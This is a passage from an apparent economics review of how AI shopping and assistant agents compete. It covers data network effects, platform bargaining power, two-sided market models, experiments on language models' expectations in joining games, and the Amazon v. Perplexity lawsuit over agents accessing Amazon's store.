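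They find that the conditions for a firm to win are the same for both kinds of learning, but the winner earns more when a product learns across users than when it learns about each customer separately. A customer who expects a product to learn about them also expects to be tied to it, and so benefits if the losing firm remains a serious alternative. The winner has to offer a better price to outweigh that benefit.

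The most relevant case for AI assistants combines learning about each user with learning across users. Imagine someone choosing between two free assistants that are equally good today. Whichever one she picks will learn her habits, and she would lose that benefit if she switched in two years, so she wants the one that will be better by then. If assistants also learn across users, that is likely to be the one most other people choose now. This gives her a reason to choose the more popular assistant, even though nothing stops her from switching later. Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google's search engine probably has a real network effect for this reason, although anyone can switch to Bing for free.

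Memory can therefore contribute to tipping, but only when combined with learning across users. Tipping also requires consumers to think ahead. In *Data-enabled learning*, a shorter article for policymakers, Hagiu and Wright (2021) doubt that most consumers do. People buying a games console know they will want one that their friends have, but few choose a chatbot by predicting which one will improve most from its future customers' use. If they compare only what the products offer today, the coordination problem disappears and an entrant can compete more easily.

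The same article gives other reasons why data usually protect a leader less well than an ordinary network does. A challenger can buy data or write a better algorithm, but a new messaging app cannot replace the friends a user has on another app. More data may stop helping after relatively few customers, or a handful of large business customers may supply enough. In speech recognition, better AI and public datasets have removed most of the advantage that customer data once gave. A firm also has to keep cleaning and analysing its data to benefit from them, whereas buyers and sellers on a classified-advertising site attract each other even if its owner does nothing.

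Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents could keep improving with more data long after older prediction systems would have stopped, and that a firm could copy each improvement to all its agents at once. But ChatGPT's developer lost some of its lead in quality while ChatGPT had far more users than any rival. If learning across users were very powerful, that lead should have grown. This is only indirect evidence about agents, because a developer may learn less from chat logs than from purchases. Exclusive records of which orders people returned, and why, would be more valuable to a leader.

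Forcing an incumbent to share its data might not help customers. Hagiu and Wright find that an entrant may compete less hard for customers if it expects to receive the incumbent's data anyway, and customers then lose the low prices it would have offered. Strict privacy rules can also favour the incumbent, since a firm that has already learned what it needs loses little when it can no longer collect new data. Their argument about sharing applies less to a rule that lets a person take a stored memory to another assistant, because only that person's data are transferred.

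### Agents that deal better with their own kind

Hadfield and Koh suggest, without testing it, that agents may collaborate better with others of the same type. Two such agents might, for example, interpret an ambiguous request in the same way or settle a delivery date in fewer messages. If so, shoppers would want the agent that most shops use, and vice versa.

Network effects could tip a market toward one type of agent only if two agents of the same type dealt with each other much better than agents of different types did. If a shared protocol let any two agents deal equally smoothly, everyone who used the protocol would benefit. Even if the gain did depend on type, it could be fairly small. Suppose a shopper saves $2 on a $100 order when the shop uses the same type of agent. An agent that half of all shops use would save its owner an average of $1 an order, while one that a tenth of shops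 use would save 20 cents. The less popular agent could make up the 80 cents by being slightly better at finding bargains.

The network effect could also be negative. Hadfield and Koh point out that another type of agent might do especially well against the popular one, for instance by learning to exploit its habits. The more people used the popular agent, the more its opponents would gain from learning to beat it, which would help to keep the market divided. Shared habits could also make it easier for sellers' agents to keep prices high together, at their customers' expense.

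### Bargaining power

Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, think the debate about data has distracted people from an older kind of network effect. When many shoppers let one agent buy for them, the agent can threaten to take all their business elsewhere. It gets better terms, which attract more shoppers, and with more shoppers it can get still better terms. The shoppers don't have to want the same product. An agent that buys torches for some people and tomatoes for others can use both groups' purchases in negotiations with Target, which sells both products. Agranat and Gal imagine an agent that represents a quarter of Target's buyers. That share would be too small to make it a monopolist in law, but Target might give in to its demands anyway.

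I would be a mistake to treat this as established, because Agranat and Gal offer an argument and no data.

 

For the loop to work, the agent must be willing to send its users to another shop, which is hard if they asked for something only Target stocks. The provider must also pass the savings on to users instead of keeping them as a fee. The discounts are limited too, since a shop won't sell at a loss for long. At present the threat to send users elsewhere is weak, because agents still send shops so few customers. If agents came to supply a quarter of a shop's customers, this would be the most worrying network effect, because a rival couldn't reproduce it with a better algorithm.

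### Reputation records

A shared record of how agents have behaved helps strangers trade, because an agent that cheats one partner can expect others to find out. More users produce more reports, which make the record more informative. This is an ordinary network effect, like the one Hagiu and Wright see in user reviews on TripAdvisor.

Whether reputation favours one provider depends on who can read the record. An open record benefits every honest agent, but if one platform keeps its records private, an agent with five good years there starts with no record on the next platform, and its trading partners have a reason to stay. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work in which traders concentrate inefficiently on a few agents with long, favourable histories, and erasing old records can prevent this. They also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records. A newcomer could then buy a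 reputation, but a good record would no longer prove that its holder had earned it. All of this is theory, and Hadfield and Koh note that the identity and registration systems such records would need do not yet exist.

### What works against tipping

Buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model have to guess which product will be popular because each of them buys at most one. Someone with two free assistants on her phone can avoid that guess by asking both about the same flight and booking the cheaper offer. Using more than one assistant, known as multi-homing, has a drawback: each assistant collects less information about her because she does some things through the other. It also weakens pooled bargaining, because an agent can't promise a shop the business of a customer who may buy through another agent.

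Agents can also multi-home on a person's behalf. In an interview with Boston University, Hagiu says he expects that agents could bypass services such as Booking.com and Uber, which would weaken those platforms' network effects and make it easier to use several of them. He adds that agents may become the new dominant platforms. Both could happen, because an agent that makes it easy to switch between booking sites may itself be hard to replace with another agent.

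Natural language gives agents a crude form of compatibility. Two agents that share no protocol can still exchange messages in English, much as two companies with different software can agree on an order by email. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, this moves the market towards the case with a single equilibrium, in which firms share the market evenly. But a message in English doesn't reliably prove who is authorised to spend money, so payments and identity will probably still need common standards, and whoever controls those standards will have some power over the rest of the market.

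A good enough algorithm may also replace a large user base. PYMNTS's *AI May Redefine What Makes Platforms Competitive* reports this argument from Pinar Yildirim, an economist at the Wharton School. Question-and-answer sites once needed many users to write answers, but a language model can now write them. Recommendations used to rely on what large groups watched or bought, whereas newer systems build a different version of the service for each person. A platform with few users can therefore compete more strongly than its size suggests.

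Yildirim's examples are mostly media platforms, and her argument applies only partly to shopping agents, because an algorithm can summarise reviews but people still have to write them. In the French authority's test, ChatGPT consulted Reddit for most of the opening questions, so it relied on posts by another company's users. New agents can still benefit from those posts, provided that they can access Reddit on similar terms.

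### Language models in network-effect games

Agents will sometimes have to judge for themselves which platform or trading partner others will choose. Two experiments tested whether language models form the expectations that Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts.

In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a joining game with 50 agents. They used GPT-5 for the main results and one of Alibaba's Qwen models as a check. The value each agent placed on joining, before any network effect, ranged from 0 to 49. Each participant added either 0.25 (a weak network effect) or 0.75 (a strong one) to everyone's payoff. The researchers chose six prices at which theory predicts 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 participants, and asked each agent how many participants it expected. In some runs the agents saw a single price and no history. In others the price changed from round to round, and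 the agents could see one, several or all of the earlier rounds.

Without history, the agents expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. The table gives the typical size of their errors in number of participants, calculated as the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Path of prices | Weak effect, shortest history | Weak effect, longest history | Strong effect, shortest history | Strong effect, longest history |
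|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Swinging, then settling | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Swinging ever wider | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

With no history, the errors were 6.7 for the weak network effect and 14.0 for the strong one. An agent that ignored the price and always guessed 25 would have an error of 17.1. GPT-5 did only a little better than this fixed guess when the network effect was strong and it had no history, and slightly worse than the fixed guess when it had a short history of swinging prices. A long history of steadily moving prices helped a great deal. One likely reason is that the right answer changes by only 10 each round when prices move steadily, which makes last round's turnout a decent guide, but can change by as much as 50 when prices swing.

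In theory, history shouldn't matter here, because a buyer who knows the price and everyone's values can calculate the equilibrium. But if the agents didn't know how values were distributed across the group, they couldn't calculate it, and some of their errors would come from missing information rather than poor reasoning.

*How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports the smaller experiment, which used six agents running on Qwen models, with values from 1 to 6 and the same two strengths of network effect. The agents again did badly without history. When the effect was weak, a history of steadily rising prices brought their expectations close to the theoretical prediction, but a history of randomly ordered prices did not. When it was strong, they kept expecting too many participants, which the researchers call "AI optimism". For example, at a price of 5.99,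 theory predicted one participant and the agents expected about four.

In that example, the agents may have found a different equilibrium instead of missing the only one. The prediction of one is correct if each agent counts only the other participants. But Liu and colleagues define N as the total number of participants, and on that definition expecting 1, 2, 3 or 4 is self-fulfilling at this price. In the game with 50 agents, the same kind of rounding can shift the prediction by at most three, so it can't explain the large errors there.

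Neither experiment shows whether a market of agents would tip. The agents' values were 1 apart and each participant added less than 1, so the games had no split between nobody joining and everybody joining. The agents also faced only one network, with no competitor. No people played the same games, so the experiments can't establish that people would have done better.

The errors would matter more in a game that can tip. If the agents in the six-buyer example expected three members when they should expect none, because their guesses lean towards the middle, four would join, and then all six. An equal error in the other direction could leave a good platform empty. If most of the agents ran on the same model, they would probably share the error, and that model's bias could decide which platform won.

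## What do models of competition between agent providers predict?

Economic models of this market predict anything from monopoly to lasting competition, usually depending on one or two assumptions. If firms compete by spending ever more on the quality of their AI models, only a few developers survive, however large the market grows. If each user relies on a single agent, even a small provider can charge merchants high fees, so selling could still be expensive in a market with many agents.

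### Training costs and the number of developers

Training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, but running it was comparatively cheap. *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of a working paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, treats these economies of scale as the main force towards concentration. The same model can also edit text, write code and help with medical diagnosis, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many products as well as many users.

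In this account, developers choose how much to spend on training and what to charge. In October 2024, fourteen companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and price competition was so strong that some observers thought the leading labs barely covered their running costs. A price that covers only running costs leaves nothing for training. Unless investors keep making up the difference, some developers have to leave the market until the rest can charge more.

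Growth in demand might seem to solve this, since a larger market can pay for more training runs. In a textbook version of competition, N identical firms choose how much to sell to customers who spend S in total. Each firm then earns S/N² before its fixed cost, F. New firms enter until S/N² equals F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

With a fixed cost of $1 billion, a $16 billion market supports four firms and a $64 billion market supports eight.

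The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why this reasoning can fail. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. In Sutton's model, firms can win customers by sinking more money into quality or advertising. A better product earns more in a larger market, so every firm spends more on it, and that spending uses up the revenue that could have supported new firms.

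The textbook model shows how complete this effect can be. Let β be the percentage by which a firm's sunk cost rises when it improves quality by 1%. Each firm keeps improving its product until the next improvement costs as much as it brings in, and new firms enter until nobody makes a profit:

βF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³ and F = S/N²

Substituting the second equation into the first removes S and gives β = 2(N − 1)²/N. If β is 4.5, the market has four firms, whatever its size.

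| Customers' total spending | Firms if the fixed cost stays at $1 billion | Firms if they compete on quality | Each firm's spending on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 4 | 4 | $1 billion |
| $64 billion | 8 | 4 | $4 billion |
| $1,600 billion | 40 | 4 | $100 billion |

Sutton tested the idea on food and drink industries in six countries. Industries that made plain goods such as salt were less concentrated in larger markets, but those that advertised heavily stayed concentrated even in large countries. AI developers have behaved more like the heavy advertisers, increasing the computing power behind frontier models about fourfold every year for 15 years, according to INET.

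The result depends on customers all wanting the same kind of quality. Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), describes makers of flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases. These companies spend a lot on research, yet the industry is fragmented because different uses need different meters. If a good shopping agent and a good coding agent required separate research, more developers could survive. At the moment, a general improvement often helps with both, which favours concentration.

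Even then, Sutton's argument limits only the number of firms that pay for frontier training, not the number of agents that run on their models.

### Why a lead may not last

Expensive research protects a developer only while its results are still worth something. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a model in which a language model loses value whenever a rival improves, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A few developers invest in capability and set prices. Many agent providers choose one developer each, and decide how complex to make the agents they build on its model. A developer's market share is

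sᵢ = Kᵢ^θ e^(−pᵢ) / (sum of the same expression for all developers)

where K is capability, p is price and θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability. Zhang and Zhang set θ at 2.5. With four developers charging the same price, one whose model is 10% more capable than the others gets about 30% of the market, and one that is twice as capable gets about 65%.

A developer that stops investing loses value because its equipment wears out, at 8% a year, and because the technological frontier moves ahead, at 10% a year. The second loss is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on competition. In one simulation, a developer with a quarter of the market stops all research in year five and has almost no customers three years later.

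That result fits how quickly customers have moved between models, but the numbers behind it are unreliable. Zhang and Zhang's formula gives a coefficient of about 2.9, which implies that an idle developer loses about 37% of its value a year. Their simulation gives a loss of 23%, which matches a coefficient of 1.5. They also describe 23% as the annual fall in the developer's market share, but at that rate it would still have about half its share after three years.

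Rapid obsolescence doesn't necessarily keep a market competitive either. It hurts a leader that eases off, but it also helps one that can keep outspending its rivals, because a developer that falls behind loses value faster, has less revenue to invest and falls further behind. In another simulation, one of four equal developers permanently raises its research spending and takes nearly the whole market within five years.

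Data feedback can have the same effect. Zhang and Zhang divide the rate at which use produces helpful data by the rate at which data go stale. In their simulations, when this ratio was below about 1.5, four developers ended up with equal shares even if one started with 10% more data. Above that, one developer took everything.

Nobody has measured the ratio for real developers. Zhang and Zhang set it at 1.2 in their main case, just on the competitive side of the 1.5 threshold. Their robustness test varied it by up to 20%, to at most 1.44, so they never tested a value above the threshold. The derivation is also inconsistent with the rest of the model. It treats the extra losses of developers that fall behind as a force that rebalances the market, but elsewhere in the model those losses widen the gap between developers. A threshold is plausible, but the 1.5 figure shouldn't guide policy.

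Cheap imitation is a stronger threat to a leader, though the paper mentions it without modeling it. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to train and earns an extra $150 million a month until rivals match it. Its developer makes $800 million if rivals need a year, but loses $400 million if they need only four months. With fast copying, many developers would sell models slightly behind the frontier, but perhaps very few would be willing to pay for the next advance.

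A shortage of chips can also keep rivals in business. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the cost of serving another request rises steeply as a developer nears its computing limit, so the developer with the best AI model raises its price and some customers switch to rivals.

Agent providers that rent a model face a different danger, which Zhang and Zhang call the "Wrapper Trap". A provider earns money from what its agent can do that the underlying model can't do alone, and each new model may take over some of those functions. If the frontier advances by 20% a year and 40% of that advance overlaps with the provider's specialised work, the provider loses 8% of the value of that work annually. It has to invent new features faster than that, while also replacing those that become outdated for other reasons. A provider with private data or physical operations is safer than one that has mostly written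 good instructions for the model it rents.

### Agents as two-sided platforms

The provider of a shopping agent needs both shoppers and merchants, and it can charge them differently. In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole modelled platforms that each set one fee for buyers and another for sellers, with payment cards as a leading example. They found that the split between the two fees matters as well as the total. Moving a dollar of the fee from shoppers to merchants can bring in more shoppers, provided that merchants don't add the dollar to those shoppers' bills. An agent that is free for shoppers and paid for by merchants may therefore reflect ordinary platform pricing rather than an attempt to drive out rivals.

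Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien, in *Chicken & Egg* (2003), studied how a new intermediary could attract two groups that are each waiting for the other to join. The newcomer can pay one group to join and recover the money from the other. If everybody can use only one intermediary, a single intermediary may serve the whole market and still earn little, because a rival could use this tactic to take its customers. Multi-homing, where users join more than one intermediary, lets several survive and can also raise their profits, because they no longer have to compete for every user.

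The same restriction to one platform produces an extreme result in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games* (Sun and Guo, 2026). Buyers and sellers each choose platform A or B, and everyone benefits from having more of the other group on their platform. If the platforms are equally good, an even split is an equilibrium. But if 51% of sellers turn out to be on A, every buyer prefers A, and then every seller does too. Only the outcomes in which everybody uses A or everybody uses B are robust to small errors in the count of users on each platform. The game doesn't allow multi-homing or let the platforms change prices, so it doesn't describe a market in which Walmart sells through several agents at once.

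Mark Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006) fits shopping agents better. In what Armstrong calls a competitive bottleneck, users choose one platform and merchants join all of them. Each platform is then the only route to its own users.

Suppose 60 shoppers use only agent A, 40 use only agent B, and a merchant can reach them only through these agents. Each shopper makes one purchase a month, which earns the merchant $10 before fees. If the merchant refuses to deal with A, it loses 60 sales, so A can charge up to $600 a month for access. By the same reasoning, B can charge up to $400. If both charge the maximum, the merchant joins both and has nothing left after fees.

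Now suppose that half of each agent's shoppers also install the other agent and use whichever one offers the merchant's products. The merchant would lose only 30 sales by leaving A, because it could still reach A's other shoppers through B.

| Shoppers' habits | Use only A | Use only B | Use both | A's highest fee | B's highest fee | Merchant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one agent | 60 | 40 | 0 | $600 | $400 | $0 |
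| Half use both | 30 | 20 | 50 | $300 | $200 | $500 |
| Everyone uses both | 0 | 0 | 100 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

In the top row, B charges the merchant as much per shopper as A does, although B is smaller. An agent with 5% of shoppers could do the same. Antitrust authorities that look only for a dominant agent could therefore miss a market in which ten small agents each charge merchants the full value of access.

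High merchant fees don't necessarily make the agents profitable. A shopper who uses only one agent is worth $10 a month to that agent, so the agents will compete for that shopper by offering free service, discounts or better models. In Armstrong's model, platforms pass on to users much of what they take from merchants. This makes the arrangement popular with users and hard for merchants to escape. When shoppers use both agents, merchants pay less, but the agents have less money to spend on free service.

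Customers who have both agents protect the merchant only if they are willing to switch between them. If 40 of the 50 people with both always shop through their favourite, 20 through each, the merchant again loses most of an agent's customers if it drops that agent. A's highest fee goes back up to $500 and B's to $400. Surveys that count how many assistants people have can therefore overstate how well merchants are protected. A merchant is better protected if its customers would come straight to its own site, which is one reason a famous retailer can bargain harder than an unknown shop.

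### When agent platforms choose the same model

Competition between platforms doesn't guarantee variety in the models behind them. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies a market in which each platform picks one model from a shared pool. Groups of users score the models differently, and each group goes to the platform whose model it scores highest, splitting evenly if there is a tie. A platform's payoff is its share of each group, multiplied by the score that group gives its model.

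In their examples there are two platforms, two models and two equally large groups of users.

| | Case 1: model 1 | Case 1: model 2 | Case 2: model 1 | Case 2: model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for group A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Score for group B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.825 | 0.625 | 0.825 |

The averages are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ. In case 1, if both platforms use model 2, they split all the users and each gets 0.4125. A platform that switches to model 1 loses group B but wins all of group A, which gives it half of 0.90, or 0.45. The other platform keeps model 2 and gets 0.40, which is better than also switching. So the platforms specialise, even though model 1 is much worse on average. In case 2, model 1 is worse for everybody and a platform that chose it would have no users, so both platforms choose model 2.

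Case 2 ends in a monoculture, although each platform has only half the users. An economist can't predict the outcome from a leaderboard of average scores, because it doesn't show whether a model that is weaker on average is the best one for some group.

Adding a better model can even make users worse off. When Wei and colleagues add a third model to case 1, both platforms adopt it and average user welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84. This would happen if, for example, the new model scored 0.91 for group A and 0.77 for group B. Group A would gain 0.01, but group B would lose 0.03 because neither platform would still offer model 2. A platform that went back to model 2 would win all of group B but earn only 0.40, compared with 0.42 from splitting all users with the other platform.

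Wei and colleagues also give a formula for how large a group of users must be for all platforms to choose that group's favourite model. The formula leaves out the number of platforms, which affects the result under their own rules. Suppose two thirds of users score model 1 at 0.8 and model 2 at 0.7, while the rest score them at 0.8 and 0.9. The formula implies that every platform can settle on model 1. If ten platforms do so, each gets a tenth of the users and a payoff of 0.08. But a platform that switched to model 2 would win the whole minority and get 0.30. Adding platforms makes small groups more attractive to serve, so it should usually encourage specialisation.

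Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with image generators. They adapted one generator into five versions and simulated platforms that served six groups with different tastes. Adding a version with distinct strengths increased variety, while adding a strong version that resembled an existing leader reduced it. Adding platforms generally improved user welfare, but never to the best possible level. Some simulations never settled, because each time one platform switched models, another had a reason to switch.

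The platforms in this analysis don't set prices, and each offers only one model. A real agent provider can use several, which would often protect minority users, but not if the provider couldn't identify them or didn't think serving them was worth the extra cost.

### Agents that recommend and agents that buy

Agents can change prices even when they serve every shopper honestly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a shopping platform and three sellers, whose products are of high (A), middle (B) and low (C) quality. The platform hosts two of the products and takes a fixed share of their sales. Without AI, shoppers see only those two, but with AI they can get all three.

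The platform can offer an assistant that recommends the two best products for each shopper, or an agent that selects the best one and asks the shopper to approve it. Both systems have exact information about how much each shopper values quality. Sellers know which system the platform uses and set their prices accordingly.

Shoppers who compare two products themselves give too much weight to whichever attribute differs more in proportion. If one product is twice as good as another but costs four times as much, they focus on its price and give its quality too little weight. An agent that chooses for the shopper doesn't make this mistake.

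An invented case shows why that can raise prices. The platform hosts A and B. Shoppers' values for A are spread evenly between $0 and $400, and each shopper values B half as much and C a quarter as much. When price stands out, they give quality only 70% of its proper weight. The model's rules then produce these results, where a shopper's gain is the product's value minus its price:

| | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Average gain per shopper | Sales of A and B per shopper |
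|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $80 | $20 | not shown | $128.16 | $51.43 |
| AI recommends two products | $77 | $14 | $3.50 | $131.60 | $46.55 |
| AI selects one product | $110 | $20 | $5 | $111.50 | $66.50 |

With either kind of AI, 55% of shoppers buy A, 30% buy B, 10% buy C and 5% buy nothing. Without AI, 57% buy A, 29% buy B and 14% buy nothing. The two kinds of AI therefore differ only in the prices they lead to. Shoppers who are distracted by price treat $10 of extra quality as if it were worth $7, so the seller of A can't charge much more than the seller of B. The agent counts the full $10, so the seller of A can raise its price. The platform's commission rises by 29%, and shoppers are worse off.

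The result depends on the products' qualities and on which products the platform hosts. If the platform hosts A and C instead, the assistant always lowers their prices and the platform's profit, and shoppers gain overall. If it hosts A and B, the assistant can also raise prices. This happens when the seller of B, which has to charge everyone the same price, earns more by leaving shoppers who care little about quality to C and charging the rest more. Guo and colleagues find that an agent that selects products can benefit both shoppers and the platform if the platform hosts A and C, but not if it hosts A and B. When the platform can choose freely, it earns at least as much with that agent as with an assistant, wherever the model allows a comparison.

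An assistant can also harm a particular shopper by showing her accurate recommendations. Guo and colleagues call this the "alignment paradox". In another invented case with the same rules, a shopper values A at $190 and B at $61.75. Without AI, she compares A with the even cheaper C and buys A for $128, a gain of $62. With the assistant, A costs $111.37 and B costs $6.73. Next to B, the price of A stands out so much that she buys B and gains only $55.02, although A was ranked first on her list and would have given her a gain of $78.63.

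These results assume that the AI knows what shoppers want and ignores the platform's commission. An agent that favoured products that pay commission could push shoppers towards A and B even when C suited them better. The model also has only one AI service, so it can't show whether competing agents would bring prices down. It predicts that the seller outside the platform, which previously had no sales, gains some because the AI can find it. So a platform could lose its power to decide which products shoppers see and still earn more from the products it hosts.

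### Auctions for each request

A user needn't choose one agent in advance if several models bid for each request. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses auctions in which the highest bidder pays its bid, answers the request and collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. The value of a request to a bidder is its expected reward minus its cost of answering.

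Bidders have a reason to bid less than the value they could create, so the winner may not be the one that would create the most. If one model could create $10 of value and bids $6, a model that could create $8 might win with $6.50, and the market loses $2 of value. In the worst case, such auctions achieve only about 63% of the best possible value. Trivedi and colleagues show that this minimum rises to about 82% if a second bidder always values the request at half the expected top value or more. Close competitors are likely when developers distil good models into cheaper ones. In simulations based on records of how different models answered the same prompts, the losses were often much smaller than the worst case.

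Such auctions could keep many specialised models in business, since a model needs to be best at only some requests. They could still leave one company running the auction. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that this company could enter its own model to make the others bid higher. That would improve competition if the company ran the auction fairly, but it would also give the company an obvious way to favour itself.

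### Assumptions and predicted structures

| Model | Decisive assumption | Predicted structure |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Vipra, as summarised by INET | Training is expensive and running a model is cheap | Pressure towards a few developers, or one |
| Sutton | Firms compete by sinking more money into one kind of quality | A few developers, however large the market grows |
| Zhang and Zhang | Models lose value as rivals improve, and use produces data | Several developers if data feedback is weak, one if it is strong |
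| Rochet and Tirole | Merchants don't pass their fees back to the shoppers who cause them | Low fees for one side and high fees for the other, with no fixed number of platforms |
| Caillaud and Jullien | Platforms can pay one side to join | One platform with low profits if users must choose, several if they can multi-home |
| Armstrong | Users choose one agent and merchants join all | Several agents, each with power over merchants |
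| Sun and Guo | Buyers and sellers each choose one platform | One platform has everybody |
| Wei and colleagues | Each platform offers one model and doesn't set prices | One shared model if it suits everyone best, specialised platforms if tastes differ enough |
| Guo and colleagues | The AI ranks products honestly and can reach outside sellers | More sellers reach shoppers, while prices may rise or fall |
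| Trivedi and colleagues | Models bid for each request and have close rivals | Many specialised models, possibly behind one auction platform |

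## Can established platforms shut out rival agents?

An established platform can often keep a rival's agent out, but it gains from doing so only if enough of the agent's users will come to the platform anyway. US law gives agents limited protection. In August 2026 a federal appeals court found that Perplexity's shopping agent probably hadn't broken anti-hacking law by using Amazon's shop. Seven weeks later Amazon blocked a different agent, Meta's Muse, for violating terms of use that Amazon's customers had accepted.

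### Whose agent does the shopping?

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish agents by who brings them to the sale. A "bring-your-own" agent comes with the shopper and carries their preferences from site to site. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform that hosts the sale, like the shoes a bowling alley rents out. In the sale of the stain remover, Gemini was the shopper's bring-your-own agent and Sparky was Walmart's bowling-shoe agent.

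A platform's own agent can use data and tools that outside agents lack, and shoppers don't have to set it up. But it may steer shoppers towards whatever the platform most wants to sell, and it may never check whether another shop is cheaper. An outside agent can compare shops, but a platform can slow it down, give it less information or block it entirely.

Platforms have some reasons to welcome outside agents, which bring their own computing power and may reduce the platform's liability for mistakes. In return, the platform learns less about its shoppers and has fewer chances to influence them. An outside agent might even bypass the platform and deal directly with one of its sellers. (One of the five economists behind the paper, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, though the paper presents its views as the authors' own.)

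Rothschild and colleagues draw a similar contrast between whole markets. In a "walled garden", a company offers people a free assistant agent but limits which service agents it can deal with, much as a phone maker controls its app store. In an open "web of agents", any assistant agent can deal with any service agent, just as any browser can open any website.

A walled garden is the only route to the people inside it, which makes it a competitive bottleneck and gives its owner power over merchants. On an open web, merchants could reach the same shoppers through another agent. Shoppers could also switch booking sites with almost no effort, so the sites would have to compete harder and would keep less of each sale.

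Openness wouldn't remove every middleman, because somebody would still have to pick out honest sellers from millions of strangers and settle disputes. If one or two services handled most searches for sellers, they could charge for a high ranking, and merchants would again depend on a few companies. A walled garden can also have benefits, such as removing fraudulent sellers and compensating shoppers when an agent makes a mistake.

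### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an assistant that can shop. When a user asks for something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Perplexity chose not to identify the assistant in a user-agent string, a short piece of text that software can use to identify itself to a website. Amazon could have used that string to detect when the assistant was active and block it.

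Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, accusing the company of secretly accessing customers' private accounts and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon really objected because AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports.

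In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary ban while a case continues) against Perplexity, finding "strong evidence" that it had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the ruling was the first to extend an earlier case, Power Ventures, to AI agents. In that case, a company kept collecting data from Facebook accounts, with the users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop.

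The ban never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had suspended it while Perplexity appealed. At the hearing, the judges wondered who had entered Amazon's computers. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the situation could be described as "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to Stockopedia.

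On 4 August the court chose a different analogy and overturned the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The court read "whoever" to mean a person or a company, so the assistant, however advanced, was only a tool, and the party accessing Amazon's computers had to be either the user or Perplexity. The user's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did, so the court concluded that the user was accessing the shop.

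The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent. The court also wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

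The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. The court limited it to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the evidence before it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that, according to a footnote in the ruling, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling also depends heavily on how Comet works. If an agent ran in its provider's data centre and contacted Amazon from there, a court could more easily find that the provider had accessed the shop.

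Treating the user as the one who "accesses" the shop may also shift the legal risk to the user. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. He sees no easy answer. If website owners can set any condition they like, people may break rules they have never read, but owners also need some legal power to keep out hostile software.

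On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026), and on 10 September the court refused to restore the ban. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the trial judge had dismissed parts of the new complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue. After more than a year, Perplexity has won the dispute over the temporary ban but could still lose the case.

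### Why Amazon blocked Muse and Walmart let it in

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse can manage email and calendars, make bookings and shop. A week later, it was the most popular free app in Apple's US store, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September.

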